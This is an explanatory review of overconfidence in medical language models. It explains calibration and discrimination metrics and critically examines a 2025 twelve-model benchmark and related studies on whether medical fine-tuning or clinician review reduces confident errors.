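# Fine-tuning and clinician review as remedies for overconfident medical language models

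## Overconfidence in medical language models and the two remedies

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of a word is likely to come next. Doctors, nurses and patients use such models to answer medical questions, summarise records and suggest diagnoses. Some of these models are general-purpose, while others are medical models, which their developers have trained further on medical text, questions or images. All of them make mistakes, and they tend to present a mistake as confidently as a correct answer. This is called overconfidence, meaning that a model's stated or implied confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Two remedies are often proposed, including in a 2025 benchmark of twelve models: fine-tuning the model for medicine and having a clinician review its output.

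Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, reproduce a typical case. A model was asked for the next best step for a 24-year-old woman who was 28 weeks pregnant, with fever, chills and a pending test for Lyme disease. It recommended tetracycline, an antibiotic doctors generally avoid in pregnancy; amoxicillin treats Lyme disease and is safe for pregnant patients. The answer gave no sign of uncertainty. Had it read "possibly tetracycline, but check that it is safe in pregnancy", a busy reader would have had a reason to check, and checking would have exposed the error.

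Some experimental evidence from outside medicine suggests that hedges help people catch a model's errors, but only when the hedges are attached to those errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to accept statements from an AI partner. When hedges were added to the 36 wrong statements and no others, acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%. When the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong statements and 13 right ones, and the fall in accepted errors was no longer statistically significant.

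Softer wording may not be enough either. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 lay people fifteen invented chatbot exchanges about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants tended to find the chatbot confident whether its phrasing was firm or tentative, and between 11% and 36% of them judged the wrong advice accurate, depending on the scenario. The scenarios did not vary tone independently of accuracy and disclaimers, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of tone, but it does suggest that many readers miss verbal hedges.

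### Where confidence can be read

A model's confidence can be read from the tone of its text, from a percentage the user asks for, or from the probabilities the model computes while producing the answer. These measures often disagree. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) criticises earlier research for lumping verbal markers of certainty together with numeric scores, and for treating abstention (declining to answer when not sure enough) as a separate problem.

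Most users see a model's confidence in its tone, such as whether an answer is worded "this is" or "this may be". To measure tone, researchers have to turn words into numbers. In one method from *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the model chooses from a list of confidence terms, each assigned a fixed probability.

A stated percentage such as "95%" is also generated text, though it looks more exact. The model produces it by the same next-fragment prediction that produced the answer. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* that the models they tested stated confidence in multiples of five, almost always above 80, whether the answer was right or wrong.

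Internal probabilities come from a different place. On a multiple-choice question the model assigns a raw score $\ell_k$ to each answer letter, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer letter it chooses. Bentegeac and colleagues found that these probabilities also skewed high, but were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers than for wrong ones.

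*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with their internal probabilities on 500 four-option medical questions in which "insufficient information" replaced the correct option. The stated confidence of LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, averaged 97%, while its internal probability averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that an even spread over four options would give. GPT-4o's two figures nearly agreed, at 86% and 88%, but it chose "insufficient information" only 38% of the time, so internal probabilities can be overconfident too.

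They are also harder to get, because many vendors do not release them, and harder to use. A free-text diagnosis has no single answer letter whose probability can be looked up, so a method has to combine the probabilities of many word fragments, some of which reflect phrasing more than diagnosis. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of estimating confidence and concluded that specialised medical vocabulary makes those based on fragment probabilities less reliable. A common substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, but each repetition takes more time and money.

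### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level $p$, a fraction $p$ of its answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, usually ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

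$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the group. Suppose a model gives only 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. The gap is 20 points and the ECE is 0.20. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 55 are right, that second group has a gap of 5 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE over all 200 is half of 0.20 plus half of 0.05, or 0.125.

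Tahermazandarani and colleagues also asked their 500 questions in the ordinary form, with the correct option included. The last column of the table gives the share of all answers that were both wrong and stated with more than 80% confidence.

| Model | Right answers | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 18.0% |
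| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 24.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 49.8% |

Mistral-7B was wrong half the time, and it gave nearly all of its wrong answers with high confidence. GPT-5, the newest of the five models, was slightly underconfident. The table shows how widely models can differ on the same questions, but GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

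A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models 2,000 questions from 20 specialties. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single ECE for all of medicine can hide poor calibration in a particular specialty.

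Boie and colleagues wrongly interpret an ECE of 0.10 as meaning that at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong. ECE counts both underconfidence and overconfidence, so a model that is always right but always states 90% confidence also has an ECE of 0.10. A direct count of confident errors should therefore be reported alongside ECE.

An average can also hide a type of case that a model handles badly. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a pilot in which a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, classified most cases correctly. On cases with conflicting information, however, its accuracy dropped to 44.4% while its mean confidence stayed at 72.8%. The pilot had only nine trials for each type of case, but conflicting information is common in clinics.

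### Discrimination

Someone who has to find the errors needs a different property, discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

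A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated. All its answers fall into one group, in which confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5. A clinician with time to check 30 of every 100 answers can only choose them at random, and will find on average 9 of the 30 errors.

Another model with the same accuracy might state 95% confidence on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one. It would be very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.29, because answers stated at 85% are never right. But a clinician who checks every answer below 90% would find all 30 errors. A simple table that replaces 85% with a low number would also make this model's confidence more accurate, but no such table can help the model that always states 70%, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

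A medical language model can state nearly the same confidence when it is wrong as when it is right. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a 2026 study, a language model predicted a complication of bleeding around the brain. Its mean stated confidence was about 74 for correct predictions and 73 for incorrect ones. Predictions with a stated confidence of 75 or above had a lower error rate than the rest, but about a quarter of them were still wrong.

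In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured discrimination and calibration on 94 quiz cases. Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate of the four models, but the confidence it stated with its first answer had an AUROC of 0.532, close to chance. Agreement across twenty repeated answers had a much higher AUROC of 0.790. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the confidence stated with the first answer had the best discrimination of the five measures (0.706) but the worst calibration (an ECE of 0.340). The margins of error overlap because there were so few cases, but the results suggest that good discrimination should not be taken as evidence of good calibration, or the reverse.

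### What fine-tuning changes

An easy fix would be to ask the model to be careful. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried this by adding warnings to the prompt that the clinical information might be incomplete. Under the strongest warning, GPT-4o's mean stated confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5%. GPT-4o-mini's confidence changed the most, by about four points. A more ambitious approach is to change the model itself.

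A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each next word fragment is. During training, software compares the model's prediction with the text that followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which makes outputs like those examples more likely. It does not add a database of facts to look up or a rule about when to be cautious.

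The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on what the examples contain. In medicine, they are medical texts, exam questions with answers, or images with reports. Kim and colleagues list Med-PaLM and Meditron among the models that developers have adapted with such material. Fine-tuning succeeds when the model gives more right answers, but an exam question paired with its correct answer doesn't show how sure the model should be, so the effect on confidence is a by-product. Suppose a model states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. If training raises accuracy to 80% and confidence stays the same, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If confidence also rises to 98%, the gap is 18 points, and little has changed for the person reading the answer.

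Confidence training instead targets the model's stated confidence, or its willingness to abstain. It rewards high confidence on right answers and penalises it on wrong ones. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that models rarely abstain because nearly all their training tasks had an answer, but they did not test this explanation. If it holds, training on more ordinary exam questions would not make models more willing to abstain, and medical fine-tuning is not interchangeable with confidence training.

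### What clinician review involves

In clinician review, a clinician checks the model's output before it affects care. In one arrangement, the clinician checks every output, so the model's confidence plays no formal part and safety depends on the clinician's knowledge and attention. In the other, referral, the clinician checks only the cases the system passes on, often because the model's confidence is low. Referral saves labour, but how much depends on how many cases are not referred and how often the model is right on them. Referral also needs a threshold, and a stricter one sends the clinician more of the model's errors but also more of its correct answers.

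People who check a machine's output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, so checking every output may not be the safer choice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, also from 2026, describes an experiment in which a system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, whatever they thought of AI or of the system's reliability.

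The bias affects some people more than others. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers thirteen studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but experts and people with more confidence in their own judgement were less likely to follow it. Much of this research concerns classifiers and other decision aids rather than language models, whose fluent explanations may be harder to resist.

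Specialists can miss a plausible-sounding error even without time pressure. Google's 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, included a model's finding of an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning dead tissue in a brain structure that does not exist (the real structure is the basal ganglia). Tangermann reports in *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* that the error went uncaught for more than a year. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the neurologist Bryan Moore eventually flagged it, and Google called it a misspelling of "basal ganglia". Even if it was a misspelling, the people who checked the paper missed a wrong anatomical term.

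### What would count as working

Showing that medical fine-tuning reduces overconfidence takes more than a higher exam score. Researchers have to compare the fine-tuned model with the model it started from, on questions absent from its training. The gap between confidence and accuracy has to narrow, and confident errors should fall as a share of all answers.

Confidence training has to improve discrimination as well as calibration, since a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence score. It also must not cause a large loss of accuracy or make the model abstain so often that it stops being useful.

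Having clinicians review every output works if they correct a substantial share of the model's errors without overturning its right answers. Their final decisions should be better than the ones they would have made alone; otherwise the model has added risk and work without any benefit. Referral sends clinicians only the low-confidence answers, so no one checks the rest. It therefore also requires that errors be concentrated among the low-confidence answers and that the error rate among the rest be low enough for a hospital to accept.

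## The 2025 benchmark of twelve models that proposed both remedies

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked twelve language models to answer medical licensing questions and state their confidence. The models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers' proposed remedies included fine-tuning for medicine and human oversight of high-risk decisions. They did not set out to test either, but one of the twelve models was a medical version of another, so the results include a small test of fine-tuning that the paper does not discuss.

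### How the benchmark worked

The 655 original questions came from 2023 licensing examinations in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 rephrased each one twice without changing the clinical details, which brought the total to 1,965. Two physicians compared a fifth of the questions with their originals and found no change in meaning.

Rephrasing the questions tests whether a result holds when the wording changes, but it doesn't test any additional medical knowledge. A model that doesn't know how to treat a disease will probably miss all three versions of the question. The sample is therefore closer to 655 questions than to 1,965 for judging how much of a result could be due to chance.

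Each model had to pick one of four options and divide 100 points of confidence among them. For example, a model that put 70 points on A, 20 on B and 5 each on C and D would have 70% confidence in A. A model with no basis for choosing would put 25 on each.

The table gives the results for all twelve models. The last two columns are differences calculated from the paper's figures. The right–wrong gap is a model's mean confidence on right answers minus its mean confidence on wrong ones.

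| Model | Right answers | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Right–wrong gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7% | 68.5% | −3.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2% | 77.9% | +18.7 | −0.4 |
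| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | +27.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 50.6% | 84.3% | +33.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +31.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 | −1.9 |

### Were the models overconfident?

The paper's main result is a correlation of −0.40 between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence on correct answers (P = .001). Omar and colleagues take this to mean that worse models tend to be more confident. The evidence is weaker than the P value suggests. That value is roughly what 60 data points would give, one for each model in each of five specialties, but the five points from a single model are not independent. Although the twelve model averages in the paper's table give a similar correlation, about −0.43, chance would produce one at least that strong about one time in six with only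 twelve models.

The correlation also compares models with one another, so it does not show whether any of them was overconfident. Seven of the twelve were overconfident by 18 to 34 points relative to their own accuracy, and the other five were not. GPT-4o was right 73.8% of the time and stated 63% confidence on average, so it was underconfident by almost 11 points.

The paper also concludes that better models' confidence is closer to their accuracy, and this mostly holds. The gap was 3 to 11 points for the three most accurate models and about 30 or more for the four least accurate. Qwen2-72B is the exception, since its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy of only 57.8%.

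### Could confidence identify the errors?

GPT-4o's problem was discrimination. Its mean confidence was 64.4% on right answers and 59.0% on wrong ones.

A gap of 5.4 points is small compared with the spread of the scores, which had a standard deviation of about 16 points for right answers and 14 for wrong ones. The paper compares averages and does not give an AUROC, but these figures allow an estimate. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, GPT-4o's AUROC was about 0.60. On the same assumption, a clinician who checked the 30 least confident of every 100 answers would find about 10 of the 26 errors, compared with about 8 if the 30 were chosen at random.

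Across all twelve models, the paper reports a mean confidence of 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, but the columns in its table average 74.4% and 72.8%. The gap is under two percentage points either way.

The paper also contains mistakes about individual models. Its abstract attributes the largest right–wrong gap, 5.4 points, to GPT-4o, but its results section attributes it to GPT-4, whose gap in the table is 1.2 points. The largest gap in the table is Llama-3-70B's, at 5.9 points. Llama-3-70B's scores were more scattered, so its confidence was not necessarily better for finding errors, and the same bell-curve estimate gives it an AUROC of about 0.57. The text also describes Qwen2-7B as the only model that was more confident when wrong, but three others were too, by amounts small enough to be chance. None of these mistakes affects the finding that confidence was a poor guide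 to errors.

### Llama-3-70B and its medical version

Llama-3-70B is a general-purpose model from Meta. Llama OpenBio is OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model described in Saama AI Labs' *Advancing Open-source Large Language Models in the Medical & Healthcare Domain*. Its developer started from Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the version of Llama-3-70B that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Omar and colleagues used the "instruct" versions of the open models, so they tested the same model before and after medical fine-tuning.

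The medical version did worse on every measure. Its accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for the original, and its mean confidence was 77.9%, compared with 57.3%. The original was underconfident by 6 points, while the medical version was overconfident by 19. About 21 points of that 25-point swing came from higher confidence and only 4 from lower accuracy. The original's average confidence was 5.9 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but the medical version's was 0.4 points lower, so it no longer helped identify wrong answers.

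The drop in accuracy could be due to chance. With 655 distinct questions, the margin of error on a difference between two models is around 5 points, although a question-by-question comparison would narrow it. The rise in confidence is far too large to be due to chance.

The cause of the rise is harder to identify. Saama AI Labs trained the model on medical instructions and also used direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more likely. If the preferred answers tended to sound more certain, this step could have raised the model's confidence independently of the medical content. Separating the two effects would require a third model trained only on the medical instructions.

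Confidence can also shift this much without medical training. Mean confidence differed by 21 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both general-purpose models from OpenAI. Among the three models with accuracy between 57% and 60%, mean confidence ranged from 57.7% to 86.5%. Stated confidence seems to vary considerably between models for reasons unrelated to medicine.

Alternatively, fine-tuning may have made the model worse at following unusual instructions, such as dividing 100 points among four options. Small medical models sometimes fail at simpler versions of this task. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, asked models for a single confidence score on each of 300 questions. A small OpenBioLLM gave no score on 266 of them, and another medical model, Medicine-Chat, gave none on 184. But the general-purpose GPT-3.5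 Turbo failed on 284, so medical training can't be the whole explanation.

The OpenBio pair is a counterexample to the claim that medical fine-tuning reliably reduces overconfidence. A single pair can't show how often fine-tuning increases overconfidence, or whether a different training method would have reduced it. Answering those questions requires comparing many pairs of medical and general-purpose models.

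### The case for the two remedies

The paper's argument for fine-tuning is that a model may state high confidence regardless of accuracy because it was never trained to regulate its uncertainty. This is a reasonable argument for confidence training, but not for the medical fine-tuning that OpenBio received.

The benchmark provides even less evidence about human oversight, because no clinician reviewed the models' answers. The two physicians who took part checked only the rephrased questions. Omar and colleagues warn of automation bias and of clinicians losing their skills, and they call for extensive clinical trials. Their results also weaken the case for using a model's confidence to decide which answers to refer to a clinician, because confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers.

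The benchmark paper also suggests combining the answers of several models, but acknowledges that this could fail too, since models that share the same miscalibration may reinforce one another's errors.

### What later studies found

Omar and colleagues submitted their paper in September 2024, so all twelve models are now old. Naderi and colleagues, some of them from the same medical school, tested a wider range of 48 models on the American College of Gastroenterology's 2022 self-assessment examination. The questions are behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. Naderi and colleagues dropped four models that rarely gave a score. The remaining 44 were all general-purpose.

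All 44 models were overconfident on average. Their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 82%, yet their mean confidence stayed between 8.0 and 9.6 out of 10. Confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.08 calculated from the paper's table. The inverse relationship in the earlier benchmark may therefore be specific to its twelve models or its method of eliciting confidence.

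OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate model and had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.100, compared with 0.375 for the web version of GPT-3.5. It was better calibrated because its accuracy was much higher (82% compared with 48%), while its mean confidence was only slightly higher (9.15 compared with 8.56).

Discrimination improved much less. The highest AUROC was 0.626, and o1-preview's was 0.576. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B scored 0.604 and 0.572, close to the rough estimates from the earlier benchmark. In the six models analyzed by question difficulty, confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder and accuracy fell.

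The same model can look underconfident in one study and overconfident in another, as GPT-4o did:

| Study | How the model gave its confidence | Right answers | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | 100 points divided among four options | 73.8% | 63.0% |
| Naderi and colleagues | One score from 0 to 10 | 74.0% | 88.6% |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | One score | 78.4% | 90.9% |

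GPT-4o was equally accurate in the first two studies, but its confidence differed by more than 25 points. Llama-3-70B went from 6 points underconfident to 29 points overconfident. The way each study asked for confidence is a likely reason. Dividing points among options makes a model consider the alternatives, whereas a model asked for a single score tends to give an 8 or 9 out of habit. On a Chinese nursing examination described in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, GPT-4o gave a score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. However, the studies also used different questions and prompts, and Naderi and colleagues suspect that their own prompt, which told models to imitate an expert, encouraged overconfidence. These differences don't affect the OpenBio comparison, because both models had the same instructions. But the finding that Llama-3-70B was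 underconfident may hold only when models divide points among options.

Newer models are better calibrated. In the 2026 study by Boie and colleagues, models answered questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had expected calibration errors of 0.060 and 0.063, about half of GPT-4o's 0.127. But Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the newer models' ratings are any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

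Good calibration on ordinary questions may not hold when the answer options change. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose the replacement only 19% of the time, half as often as GPT-4o. GPT-5's mean confidence fell from 81% to 69%, still 50 points above its accuracy.

That drop in confidence was still useful. GPT-5 stated more than 80% confidence on about 23% of its wrong answers, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. A clinician who reviewed every answer with stated confidence at or below 80% would have seen most of GPT-5's errors and missed most of GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o abstained more often. Abstention and stated confidence can therefore rank models differently, and a test of only one could put these two in the wrong order.

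The experiment is a harsh test of abstention. Although the paper's title refers to missing clinical information, the researchers removed only the correct option and left the patient description intact. A model could reasonably conclude that the information was sufficient and that the right answer wasn't listed, but it had no way to indicate this. Some of the figures for LLaMA-3-8B are also inconsistent, because the researchers report more confident errors (82.8% of answers) than errors of any kind (79.8%).

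The twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, but overconfidence remains a concern with the frontier models of 2026. These newer models scored below radiologists on an imaging test that penalised confident errors, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

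## Medical models compared with general-purpose models

In the 2025 benchmark, Llama OpenBio was more confident and somewhat less accurate than the general-purpose model it came from. A difference between one pair of models could be due to chance. In other researchers' comparisons with general-purpose models, a medical model was more overconfident on medical jargon, results were mixed on medical images, and medical models did better on simple medical facts.

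### UltraMedical on medical jargon

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Meta, with UltraMedical, a version with the same architecture and size that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. Keng and Sun built two tests from sentences in patients' health records.

In the jargon understanding test, the model must pick the right definition of a medical term, shown in a sentence, from five options. The wrong options define similar terms. For "aorta", one describes the vein that returns blood from the head and arms. In the jargon identification test, the model must decide whether a term is jargon, meaning a specialised term that a lay person would probably not understand. Half the terms are labelled "jargon", so guessing would score 50%.

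| Test | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (95% interval) | UltraMedical (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon understanding | 1,495 | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Jargon identification | 2,990 | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The two-point difference in understanding could be due to chance. It shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The gap in identification is statistically significant and persisted under all five versions of the prompt, but neither model did well, and UltraMedical was barely better than random guessing.

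Keng and Sun measured confidence by the models' internal probabilities and plotted accuracy against it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed closer to the line of perfect calibration on both tests, while UltraMedical was less accurate than its confidence implied when that confidence was high, which is when a reader would be most inclined to trust it.

The models also made different mistakes. On 565 identification questions, one model was right and the other was wrong. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 of these, and in all but one case it had called an ordinary term jargon, such as "vaccination" or "elevated". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was wrong on the other 197, and in all but one case it had missed a term labelled as jargon, such as "dressings" in a note about surgery.

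UltraMedical also assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers. The average gap between the raw scores of the two answers was 3.04 on UltraMedical's 368 errors and 1.64 on the general-purpose model's 197. With two options, a gap of 3.04 corresponds to about 95% confidence and a gap of 1.64 to about 84%.

Some labels in the identification test may be wrong. All the terms come from a collection in which experts had marked words that a person with a seventh-grade education would find hard. Keng and Sun relabelled a term as ordinary if software judged its medical definition close enough to a non-medical dictionary definition. Some terms labelled ordinary may therefore be ones that an expert thought lay readers would struggle with. The reported figures imply that both models failed on the same 1,035 or so questions, more than a third of the test, and wrong labels may explain some of these failures.

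Such labels would make UltraMedical's tendency to call terms jargon look worse than it is. The understanding test is better evidence because it takes its definitions from a standard medical vocabulary, so the labels do not affect it. UltraMedical was more overconfident on that test too.

Keng and Sun also looked inside the models. The raw score $\ell_k$ for answer $k$ is a sum of contributions from the model's parts:

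$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_j\, c_{jk}$$

Here $c_{jk}$ is what part $j$ adds to the score of answer $k$, and $w_j$ is a multiplier, normally 1. These models have 1,056 such parts, and the same four were best at understanding jargon in both models. This suggests that fine-tuning left the knowledge in the same parts and changed how much some parts add to an answer's score.

To test this, Keng and Sun used 1,200 training examples to find better multipliers for the identification test, changing nothing else in the model. In UltraMedical, the procedure almost switched off two parts that favoured the answer "jargon". UltraMedical's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while the general-purpose model's fell by one percentage point. These changes closed only about half of the gap between the models, although Keng and Sun describe them as closing it.

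The experiment fits the idea that fine-tuning amplified a tendency the model already had, but it does not show that medical content was responsible. Keng and Sun acknowledge that UltraMedical's particular training data or procedure could be the cause. They tried to train a controlled version of their own, but it was too unreliable to use.

### Medical images

Models that answer questions about scans give less consistent results. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four such models 1,179 closed-ended questions from three collections and had them state their confidence. The table shows each model's results before and after a correction the researchers designed. ECE and AUROC are given as percentages, so an ECE of 44.28% is 0.4428 on the scale used earlier, and an AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

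| Model | Type | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-med-7B | Medical | 44.28% | 26.22% | 49.48% | 55.07% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | General-purpose | 32.70% | 18.07% | 56.35% | 57.02% |
| Molmo-7B | General-purpose | 27.68% | 19.75% | 51.92% | 55.28% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.62% | 14.48% | 49.64% | 59.32% |

Du and colleagues compare LLaVA-1.5-med-7B with Molmo-7B and suggest that fine-tuning on medical examples may harm calibration. But different groups built these two models, and their designs and general training data also differ. LLaVA-NeXT-7B is a closer match because it comes from the same family as the medical model and uses the same underlying language model, Mistral-7B. The medical model's ECE is 16.6 points higher than Molmo-7B's and 11.6 points higher than LLaVA-NeXT-7B's. Even the second comparison is imperfect, because LLaVA-NeXT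 is an upgrade of the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5.

MedVLM-R1 is also a medical model, and it had the lowest ECE of the four. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for good answers instead of training it to imitate examples. The training method may therefore matter more than the medical content, although MedVLM-R1 differs from the other models in more than its training method. The results tables omit the models' accuracy, so it's unclear how much of any difference in ECE comes from higher confidence and how much from more wrong answers.

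General-purpose models can be just as badly calibrated on medical images as medical models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.457 for Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence and 0.461 for InternVL3-8B's on one group of questions. Both are slightly higher than the average ECE for the medical model LLaVA-1.5-med-7B, though the questions were not the same.

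Du and colleagues based their correction on police interrogation. The first prompt warns the model that it will be punished for a confident wrong answer, and the model answers and states its confidence. A second prompt challenges the answer, and the model replies. Then another model, the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct, uses the question, answer, stated confidence and reply to produce a new confidence score. It does not receive the image, so it can assess only how well the first model defended its answer.

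The warning alone lowered the medical model's ECE only slightly, from 44.28% to 42.47%, while the full procedure lowered it to 26.22%. However, AUROC rose only from 49.48% to 55.07%, which is still close to chance. The correction probably worked mostly by making the model less confident in all its answers, including the right ones. A clinician using the new scores to decide what to check would still have to check most of the answers to catch most of the errors.

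When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-med-7B for several guesses with a probability for each, its AUROC was exactly 50% on all three datasets, the same as if it had given every answer equal confidence.

Platt scaling can lower expected calibration error (ECE) without interrogating the model. It fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong, then uses the curve to adjust the model's confidence scores. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Platt scaling reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's ECE from 0.457 to 0.160 on one group of questions but raised it from 0.218 to 0.224 on another. A rising curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

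### Simple medical facts

The main evidence in favour of medical models comes from *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 3,000 statements for models to judge true or false. Judging each one requires a single fact, such as whether a drug is safe in a given disease, and no chain of reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, for example, wrongly accepted a statement that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug.

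Two medical models, Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B, were right 82% and 83% of the time. That matched the average for OpenAI's models and was above the 68% average for the general-purpose Llama 3 models. The test contains three false statements for every true one, so a program that always answered "false" would score 75%. Many of the small general-purpose models did worse.

The medical models were also better calibrated. The general-purpose models moved erratically between overconfidence and underconfidence. MeLLaMA-13B was close to perfectly calibrated at 50% confidence and above, but overconfident below that. Meditron-7B was overconfident between 40% and 80%, and Li and colleagues call its calibration "far from satisfactory".

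Judging by the paper's definitions, these curves probably plot the probability a model gives to "true", rather than its confidence in the answer it prefers, against the share of statements that are true. Confidence in the preferred answer to a true-or-false question should be at least 50%, and the curves run well below that. The plot is a legitimate test of calibration, but it does not directly show how often a model's confident answers are wrong.

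The comparison is also uneven. The general-purpose models whose curves Li and colleagues discuss have between 3 and 8 billion weights, while the medical ones have 7 and 13 billion. None of the general-purpose models is Llama-2-7B, the model Meditron-7B came from. The medical models' advantage could therefore come from their size or their starting points.

Both findings could be right, since choosing a definition for a term is a different task from checking a single fact. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that the reliability of a model's confidence depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question, so a result from one test may not hold for another.

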